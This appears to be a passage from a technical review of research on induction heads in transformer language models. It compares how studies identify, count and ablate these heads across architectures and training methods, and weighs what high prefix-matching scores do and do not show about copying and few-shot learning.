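S and colleagues can't establish this because they trained only one model, from one random seed, and had no matched model with standard attention. Each layer of their model has its own bottleneck, so nothing in the design prevents induction heads from forming in several layers. Clustering also occurs without MLA. In Xu's GPT-2-style model, which has standard attention, four of the five induction heads are in layer 8. S and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and warn that the layer number is specific to their model.

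A more direct test would check whether the compressed vectors identify the preceding token, which induction heads need for matching. S and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read several properties from these vectors, but not the preceding token. At layer 12, the classifiers recovered the current token 73% of the time from the compressed vector, compared with 97% from the full vector. The bottleneck would be a much more convincing explanation if only layer 12's compressed vectors retained the preceding token well.

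### Models that copy or reuse their layers

Depth growth is a way to save computation by training a shallow model first, then adding layers by copying existing ones. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models with the same final depth of 36 layers and 16 heads per layer:

- an ordinary model with about 3 billion parameters
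- a grown model, which started with four layers and repeatedly gained a copy of its middle four
- a looped model with 28 distinct layers, which runs an eight-layer block twice between ten opening and ten closing layers

All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. When the grown model went from eight layers to 12, for example, its layers were ordered 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, where each number is a layer of the eight-layer model. The copies were identical at first but then trained independently.

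Kapl and colleagues scored every head on 1,000 repeated blocks of 50 random tokens and took the top 2%, or 12 of 576. They traced the grown model's 12 heads back through the copying to four heads in the original four-layer model. Ten came from heads 2.9 and 2.10, which already had high scores before the first copying. The other two came from heads that scored low at first and developed later.

Each head in the four-layer model has nine versions in the final model, counting the original. Seven versions of head 2.9 are among the 12 strongest induction heads, as are three copies of head 2.10. The original head 2.10 just missed the top 12.

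The timing of the copying helps explain why. According to the published schedule, the first copying happened after about 2,750 updates, or 6.5 billion tokens. By the formula from Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads should emerge after a little over 300 updates at this batch size and context length. The four-layer model therefore had time to form strong induction heads before copying multiplied them. Each early growth step briefly lowered the scores, but they soon recovered.

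Growth also changes which layers hold induction heads. Layer 2 is the third of four layers in the starting model, near the end, where very small models usually have their induction heads. In the final model it is the third of 36, far earlier than induction heads appear in most standard models. Copies of its heads have the same head number and are separated by multiples of four layers.

Copying explains this spacing better than the architecture does. The 3-billion-parameter models leave out rotary position embeddings, which supply position information to attention, in every fourth layer. But the ordinary model has the same arrangement, and its strong heads show no comparable repetition.

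In the looped model, strong heads also recur eight layers apart. Each pair is one head used twice, with the same weights but different inputs. Kapl and colleagues score each use separately, so they count 576 heads, although only 448 are distinct. Anyone surveying looped models has to specify which total they use, because an induction head in the repeated block can count once or twice.

The strongest heads in the grown model finished with higher average scores than those in the ordinary model, while the looped model finished close to the ordinary one. The top-2% rule can't show whether growth also increased the number of induction heads. Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so the differences in average score could be partly due to chance. The origin of each head is more certain, because the copying schedule determines it exactly.

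### Training without a reward for copying

Language models normally learn from every token in their training text, including those they could predict by copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) removed the incentive to copy with a method called Hapax, which ignores the model's error on any token that completes a pair already seen in the same passage. In "Doctor Okafor rang and Doctor Okafor", the model's error on the second "Okafor" would not affect training. The rule excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

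One experiment compared two models with the same design and data as Pythia 1B, one trained normally and one trained with Hapax. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads exceeded a prefix-matching score of 0.8 at some point in training. With Hapax, only one did, and its score rose gradually instead of suddenly. Two more pairs with different random seeds gave similar results, with eight and nine heads after normal training and one and two with Hapax.

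Twelve heads are 9.4% of the total, well above the 1–4% in most surveys, and Xu counted only three induction heads in Pythia 1B itself. Different counting rules explain at least part of the gap. Şahin and colleagues include every head that ever scored above 0.8, even though many later weakened, while Xu counts only heads that qualify at the end of training. Xu's single-pair test is also harder for some heads to pass.

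The Hapax model copied poorly because of which tokens it ignored, rather than because it had fewer to learn from. Şahin and colleagues trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens, almost a third of the total, chosen at random. After 5,000 updates, the control copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the normal model and 13.3% for the Hapax model.

Some heads in the Hapax model still matched prefixes, but many of them didn't copy. Of the ten heads with the highest scores, six lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

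Prefix matching may persist because the components it relies on have other uses. For example, models need previous-token heads to assemble words from several tokens, and later heads can respond to the information those heads provide. To test this, Şahin and colleagues inserted the output of layer 4 from the normal model into the untrained model. They took this output after 5,000 updates, when layer 4 had a strong previous-token head. The highest prefix-matching score among later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that scored highest after this change were among the top five in the fully trained model.

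This suggests that a head's random starting weights affect how likely it is to become an induction head. But the effect is small, and other conditions can override it, as they did in Fittschen and colleagues' three training runs.

Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress induction heads directly, with less success. In one attempt, they penalised the model for prefix-matching attention on its training text. Prefix-matching scores fell, but the model still learned to copy random tokens by attending to a position next to the usual target. Presumably a previous-token head had already copied the target token's identity to that position. A standard survey would find few or no induction heads in this model, even though the model can copy.

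In a smaller model with 160 million parameters, resetting the weights of any head whose induction score exceeded 0.3 during training led to about three times as many heads above 0.25 as normal training did. Training seems to produce copying as long as it reduces prediction error, which may be why induction heads appear in so many different models.

### Hybrid models

Some newer models replace most of their attention layers with state-space layers, such as Mamba layers. A state-space layer reads the text in order and updates a memory of fixed size, instead of looking back at every earlier token. It has no attention weights in the usual sense, so the prefix-matching score applies only to the remaining attention layers.

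The most direct evidence about induction in such hybrids is from *Jamba* (2024), which introduced a family of models from AI21 Labs. It reports 12 heads that resembled induction heads in a 1.3-billion-parameter version with only three attention layers (4, 12 and 20), with some in each layer. When the model was shown film reviews, each followed by "Sentiment:" and a label, these heads attended from the final colon to the earlier labels.

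An induction head should attend to those labels, since each one follows an earlier colon. But "Passage:" also contains a colon, so a head that matched only the current token would also attend to the first words of the reviews. The heads may match more than one token, or they may simply recognise labels. The developers call the finding anecdotal, and they didn't score the heads on repeated random tokens.

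*Jamba* shows an example induction head in the first attention layer, where a standard transformer can't have one. The Mamba layers before it could explain this, because they can pass information from each token to the next, as a previous-token head does. *Jamba* also reports that the model works about as well without explicit position information, which suggests that the Mamba layers already provide information about position. Induction heads in hybrid models may therefore not need two attention layers.

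A comparison with other models suggests that the attention layers matter. On the film reviews, a pure Mamba model scored 48.8%, an attention-only model 84.1%, and the hybrid 90.9%. The pure Mamba model often gave answers such as "Very Good" instead of the labels in the prompt.

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, looked for function-vector heads in two other hybrids, Zamba2 1.2B and Hymba 1.5B. On tasks that required recalling facts, such as a country's capital, the most important heads were mostly in the attention layers. This fits the finding in *Jamba*, but it doesn't show where induction heads are, because function-vector heads are a different kind.

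State-space layers may also retrieve information in their own way. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a mechanism in which "gather" heads collect a segment of text into one position and "aggregate" heads in a later layer retrieve the relevant segment. In an example from *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), a gather head moves the contents of "scallops:50" to the line break after it, and an aggregate head reads the number from there. An aggregate head might score low on prefix matching because it attends to the line break instead of the token after the earlier match. Researchers can find both kinds of head by ablation, which also works in layers without attention weights.

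Anyone surveying hybrid models would have to decide whether to include state-space heads in the total. Zamba2 1.2B has 192 attention heads and 2,368 state-space heads, so ten induction heads would be 5% of its attention heads but 0.4% of all its heads.

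## Whether high-scoring heads do the copying

High-scoring heads do some of a model's copying, but removing the highest-scoring ones can leave most of it intact. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removed the five heads with the highest induction scores from each of six models. This eliminated 60.8% of the benefit that GPT-2 small gets from a repeat, but only 3.6% of the benefit in GPT-2 large.

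A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends on one artificial input. To check what high-scoring heads do, researchers have also analysed their weights without giving the model any text. They have also removed these heads and tested the model on a wider range of tasks.

### Eigenvalue tests

A head's weights largely determine which logits it raises when it attends to a given token. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix gives a square table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each diagonal entry shows how much attending to a token raises that token's own logit.

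Olsson and colleagues summarise the table by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a mix of tokens that the head turns into a multiple of the same mix, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. If it is positive, attending to those tokens makes the same tokens more likely. The measure is:

- copying by eigenvalues = sum of the eigenvalues ÷ sum of their absolute values

The result runs from −1 to 1. The next table shows three invented heads in a model with only two tokens.

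| Head | Effect of each token on its own logit | Effect of each token on the other's logit | Eigenvalues | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +2 | +1 | 3, 1 | 1 |
| Writes the other token | 0 | +2 | 2, −2 | 0 |
| Suppresses | −2 | −1 | −3, −1 | −1 |

The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries, so a positive sum means that the head copies on balance, though it may still suppress some tokens.

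The test for prefix matching has to involve two heads, because an induction head matches the current token against a mark that an earlier head left. For one earlier head, the relevant matrix is:

- W = Eᵀ · QK · OVₚ · E

E is the embedding matrix, OVₚ belongs to the earlier head, and QK belongs to the later head. Each entry of W is the attention score that a current token gives to a position preceded by a particular token. The diagonal covers cases where the two tokens match, so a large positive sum along it means the later head gives high attention scores to positions preceded by the current token. Olsson and colleagues calculate W for every earlier head, weight each matrix by how strongly that head attends to the previous token in ordinary text, and add up the diagonal of the combined matrix.

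In small attention-only models, they plotted both weight-based measures against the corresponding behavioural scores and found good correlations, but gave no coefficients. Their earlier work also supports the scores, because every induction head in its small models had both the matching term and positive OV eigenvalues. In models of this kind, a head that behaves like an induction head on random tokens very probably uses the two-head mechanism.

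Most surveys cover models that are harder to check this way. Their MLPs change the vectors between the embedding and the head, which the formula for W leaves out. The formula also leaves out the query-based mechanism reported in GPT-2. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour partly because this kind of analysis becomes much more complicated in large models.

Prefix-matching and copying scores can disagree in their largest model, even though they agree in small ones. Three of its heads have prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94, and copying scores of 0.89, 0.20 and 0.69 respectively. A survey of attention alone would rank the strongest copier last of the three, because its prefix-matching score is the lowest. The head with a copying score of 0.20, which helps with translation, still copies far more than chance would predict.

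### How little induction heads use position

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, tests a different property: how far a head's weights allow it to respond to distance. The measure applies to models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head's attention score for a token Δ positions back then has two parts:

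- attention score = xᵢᵀ · G · xⱼ + xᵢᵀ · P(Δ) · xⱼ

G is the QK circuit without any rotation, so the first part depends only on the contents of the two positions. P(Δ) is the change that the rotation makes at distance Δ. Bento's measure, ρ, compares their sizes:

- ρ = the average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² ÷ ‖G‖²

The bars stand for the size of a matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. Some pairs of numbers rotate quickly with distance and others very slowly. A head that relies on the slow pairs can have a low ρ, because those pairs rotate little over the distances Bento sampled.

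Bento calculated ρ for every head in four models and compared it with the head's induction score on repeated random sequences.

| Model | Rank correlation between ρ and induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | −0.74 | Lowest 14% of heads by ρ |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | −0.71 | Lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.55 | Lowest 17% |
| Mistral 7B | −0.59 | Lowest 30% |

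These results help rule out the possibility that the strongest heads score highly just by attending a fixed distance back. That would require them to respond strongly to distance, which they have unusually little capacity to do.

However, a head with a low ρ is not necessarily an induction head. The lowest 30% of Mistral 7B's 1,024 heads by ρ is about 307 heads. Even if 3% of the model's heads were induction heads and all of them were in this group, about nine in ten heads in the group would be doing something else. For example, a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token also compares contents and could have a low ρ. The measure doesn't show whether a head uses the marks from a previous-token head, and it ignores the OV circuit, so it provides no evidence about copying.

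Induction heads strongly tend to have low ρ, but the evidence doesn't support Bento's claim that low ρ is necessary for induction. The correlations, from −0.55 to −0.74, account for about 30–55% of the variation in the heads' ranks. Bento also tested only rotary models without bias terms (constants added to the queries and keys), so the results don't extend to GPT-2.

### Scoring the links between heads

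Wang uses weights to estimate which heads can pass information to each other. The score, called a coupling coefficient, generalises one that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

- C = ‖R · W‖ ÷ (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

W is now the earlier head's OV circuit. R is the part of the later head that reads from the residual stream. This is its QK circuit for a link through the keys or queries, and its OV circuit for a link through the values. C is high when the later head reads mainly from the directions that the earlier head writes to. If the directions were random, C² would average 1/d, where d is the dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, that average would be 1/768.

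GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads, three for each pair of heads in different layers. Wang kept the 1,051 that were unusually strong for their type and for the number of layers they span. A standard clustering algorithm then divided the linked heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained the five heads that scored highest for induction on repeated random tokens. Head 4.11, a previous-token head, had the strongest key link into each of those five heads.

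Wang's map used no information about induction, so it is independent evidence that the high-scoring heads belong to the two-head circuit. But C has no sign, so a head that attends less to positions just after an earlier copy of the current token could have as strong a key link as one that attends more to them. Only a signed measure, such as the sum along W's diagonal, would distinguish the two. Wang also describes the links as potential connections, which a model may or may not use on a given text.

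In another experiment, Wang deleted two directions from the residual stream, chosen because they carry much more information about position than about tokens. This removed 82–96% of the copying benefit in six models, which seems to conflict with Bento's finding. Both findings can be true, because previous-token heads need position even if induction heads don't. The deletion also did general damage, raising the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats.

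### Removing the five strongest heads

To measure copying, Wang gave each model a block of 128 random tokens twice and calculated the copying gain, which is the average loss on the first copy minus the average loss on the second. Wang then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measured how much of the gain disappeared.

| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Share of all heads | Gain lost without them | Heads in community | Gain lost without community |
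|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2, 7.10 | 3.5% | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 7.2, 9.9, 11.1, 12.1, 18.5 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 16.0, 16.9, 17.4, 19.4, 22.17 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 6.1, 6.6, 8.0, 8.1, 8.8 | 3.5% | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 4.6, 4.10, 5.0, 5.6, 8.2 | 3.5% | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 3.11, 5.1, 5.5, 6.2, 13.24 | 0.5% | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% |

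The heads in the first row are the same five that earlier papers separately named in GPT-2 small, and the Pythia 160M list includes both heads that Xu found in that model. Different tests therefore agree well on which heads score highest. A loss above 100% means the model predicted the second copy worse than the first.

The figures for GPT-2 small are the most convincing. Removing five random heads from the same layers destroyed only 0.5% of the gain, and removing 30 destroyed 1.9%. GPT-Neo's result is weak evidence, since removing 32 random heads from outside the community destroyed 63.5% of the gain. In GPT-2 large and Pythia 2.8B, the communities are so large that removing a whole one is weak evidence about particular heads.

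GPT-2 medium still copies well without its five strongest heads. Its loss on the second copy rises from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 54% instead of 82%. Wang attributes results like this to other heads compensating, but part of the reason may simply be that many induction heads were left in place. Most surveys find that 1–4% of heads are induction heads, so GPT-2 medium could have four to 15 of them and GPT-2 large seven to 29. Removing heads one by one in order of score would help show how much the lower-ranked induction heads contribute.

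Wang also removed parts of GPT-2 small's community separately.

| Removed from GPT-2 small | Heads | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The community's other non-induction heads | 24 | 13.5% |
| Both of the above | 25 | 72.9% |
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Head 4.11 and the other 24 heads evidently compensate for each other, because removing them together reduces copying far more than the separate removals combined. The 24 probably include other previous-token heads. If so, removing all 25 leaves the five induction heads in place but without the previous-token information they use to find matches, which would explain why so much copying disappears.

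Some of the 25 heads may also copy tokens. The 25 include name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which behave like induction heads on random tokens. Wang's label "non-induction" therefore means only that a head was not in the top five.

### Pattern tasks with made-up labels

The score is defined by how well a head copies random tokens, so a stronger test is whether high-scoring heads matter on other tasks. Crosbie and Shutova tested this on few-shot tasks, in which the prompt shows several solved examples and the model has to solve another. In one task, the label is "Foo" if four letters repeat a pair, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they are random. In others, the model labels word pairs by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. The labels are arbitrary, so the model has to learn how to use them from the examples.

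Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads with averages. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table gives accuracy in percent for selected tasks. Guessing would score 50% on the two-label tasks and 25% on the four-label task.

| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
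| Llama 3 8B, word pairs with two labels, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

The largest drop from removing 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, and the largest from removing 3% was 39.8. Both were on the repeated-letters task in Llama 3 8B.

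A second experiment left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to the current one. In Llama 3 8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern usually hurt performance more than removing the heads. The heads' contribution therefore depends on where they attend, as expected if they perform induction.

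The pattern is broader than exact matching, though. At the final colon, a head that matched only the current token would attend equally to every earlier label, whether "Foo" or "Bar". In an example from Llama 3 8B, the highest-scoring head attended mostly to the correct label, so it must have used more than the colon.

Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. On a task of judging whether sentences are subjective, removing the highest-scoring 1% of heads from Llama 3 8B reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On classifying film reviews, the benefit fell by 113%, so the examples now lowered accuracy. On a hate-speech task, removing the high-scoring heads reduced the benefit no more than removing random ones.

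### Function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt argue that function-vector heads explain most of the few-shot damage in earlier ablation studies. They find these heads in three steps.

1. Give the model prompts with ten examples of a task, such as words and their antonyms, and record the head's average output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompts no longer show the task.
3. Insert the average output from the first step into a shuffled prompt, and measure how far the probability of the right answer rises.

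A head scores well if its output alone indicates which task the model should perform. When Yin and Steinhardt added the average outputs of the top 2% of these heads and inserted the sum into shuffled prompts, most models, though not Pythia 2.8B, regained most of their accuracy.

They then ranked the heads in 12 models by either induction score or function-vector score and removed the top 1% to 20%. Removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, in line with Crosbie and Shutova's results. Removing function-vector heads instead reduced it even more, especially in larger models.

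The induction and function-vector scores are correlated, however, so a long list of induction heads will also contain function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. When they instead spared the top induction heads, removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

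In most of the 12 models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads do not overlap, so removing the top 2% of induction heads takes out the same heads whether or not the function-vector heads are spared. The difference comes from larger removals, which reach function-vector heads further down the induction ranking. These results are therefore weaker evidence about the strongest induction heads than about the next group down.

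Training may explain why the scores are related, since many function-vector heads in the Pythia models began as induction heads. Strong induction heads appear after about 1,000 of 143,000 training updates and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. They suggest that induction helps heads learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may keep doing induction alongside other work, which would dilute their attention and lower their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation because function-vector heads with low induction scores also matter, but that explanation doesn't account for heads that never had a high induction score.

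### Two meanings of in-context learning

The finding that induction heads hardly matter for few-shot accuracy appears to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who proposed that these heads drive most in-context learning. Much of the conflict comes from different uses of the term "in-context learning". Yin and Steinhardt measure accuracy on tasks demonstrated with examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues measure how much a longer context improves prediction, by comparing the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens.

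Induction heads do matter by the second measure. In Olsson and colleagues' small attention-only models, almost all of the gain came from induction heads, and removing most other heads increased it. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the gain more than removing function-vector heads did, even when they spared heads that ranked highly for both. The gap narrowed in larger models. In their smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

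The two measures test different abilities. Later parts of a text repeat names and phrases from earlier parts, so a head that copies them lowers the loss. The antonym of a new word usually doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model can't copy it and has to recognise the task instead. Feucht and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since removing token copiers from Llama 2 7B ruined its copying of random tokens but not its translation.

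The choice of metric doesn't fully explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, because they also measured few-shot accuracy. Their tasks may explain more of it. The correct answer is a label that appears several times in the prompt, so a head can solve the task directly by attending to the right label and copying it. Function-vector heads among the top 1% or 3% could also have caused some of the damage, but Yin and Steinhardt didn't test Llama 3 8B or InternLM2-20B. Repeating the label tasks with function-vector heads left intact would separate the two explanations.

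### Training a model to score higher

If high-scoring heads were the main cause of few-shot ability, strengthening them through training should improve that ability. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested this by adding short copying exercises to the training text. Each exercise contained 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same tokens again, either in the original order or reversed. At the start of training, half of the natural passages came with an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero. For each model size, a control model trained only on natural text from the Pile, with the same number of updates.

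The study trained models of three sizes with three random seeds each. In the next table, "with exercises" refers to copying in the original order. The first two head counts are exceptions and are for a mix of both orders, which performed best at those sizes. The counts include only the best head in each layer, and only if it scored above zero, which presumably means noticeably above zero.

| Measure | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
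|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, natural text only | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Induction heads, with exercises | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Perplexity, natural text only | 21.8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |
| Perplexity, with exercises | 25.8 | 17.9 | 14.9 |

In the two smaller sizes, the exercises produced slightly more induction heads, and the first strong ones appeared two or three layers earlier. At a billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had twice as many induction heads as the one trained with the exercises, and its early peaks were higher. So the paper's summary that the exercises "reliably" increase induction activity doesn't hold at the largest size. Reversed exercises also didn't produce heads for backward copying, since no head put more than about 4% of its attention on the earlier copy of the current token.

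The higher scores brought no clear benefit. Average accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks differed by at most 0.3 points between the natural-text control and the closest or best version with exercises. On 19 simpler few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the versions were similar at the two smaller sizes, but the control was clearly better at a billion parameters. The exercises also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text, perhaps partly because they replaced some of the natural text it would have learned from.

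At a billion parameters, removing the highest-scoring heads lowered accuracy on the 19 tasks by 19.5% in the natural-text model and 14.5% in the one that had practised copying in the original order. Removing random heads lowered it by 4.0% and 2.6%, respectively. The paper concludes that the model relies more on induction heads produced by natural text, while the copying exercises produce redundant ones.

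The evidence for that conclusion is modest. The rule was to remove the top 2% of heads in each layer, but with 12 to 24 heads per layer, this meant removing one head from every layer, including the first, where no induction head can exist. The billion-parameter natural-text model had 12 heads with a noticeable induction score, and 18 of the 30 heads removed from it were not among them. The measurements are also noisy, since removing random heads raised accuracy by 17.0% in the smallest natural-text model. The results do show that raising induction scores isn't a dependable way to improve few-shot performance.

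### What a high score supports

A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the token to be copied when a random sequence repeats. Stronger claims about the head, such as that it does the copying, need other evidence.

| Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The head raises the logit of the token it attends to | A copying score, or OV eigenvalues in a small attention-only model |
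| It uses the two-head mechanism | A test of which earlier heads supply its keys |
| The model needs it for copying | Removing it alone and with other high-scoring heads, compared with random heads from the same layers |
| It helps with a few-shot task | Removing it on that task while sparing function-vector heads |

Removing the top-scoring few percent of heads usually damages copying much more than removing random heads does, so the top-scoring group very probably contains heads that do some of the copying. The ranking doesn't show how much each of these heads contributes, or how much copying the heads below the cut-off could do. A survey that measures only attention can therefore report how many heads show the induction pattern, but not how many heads the model uses to copy.
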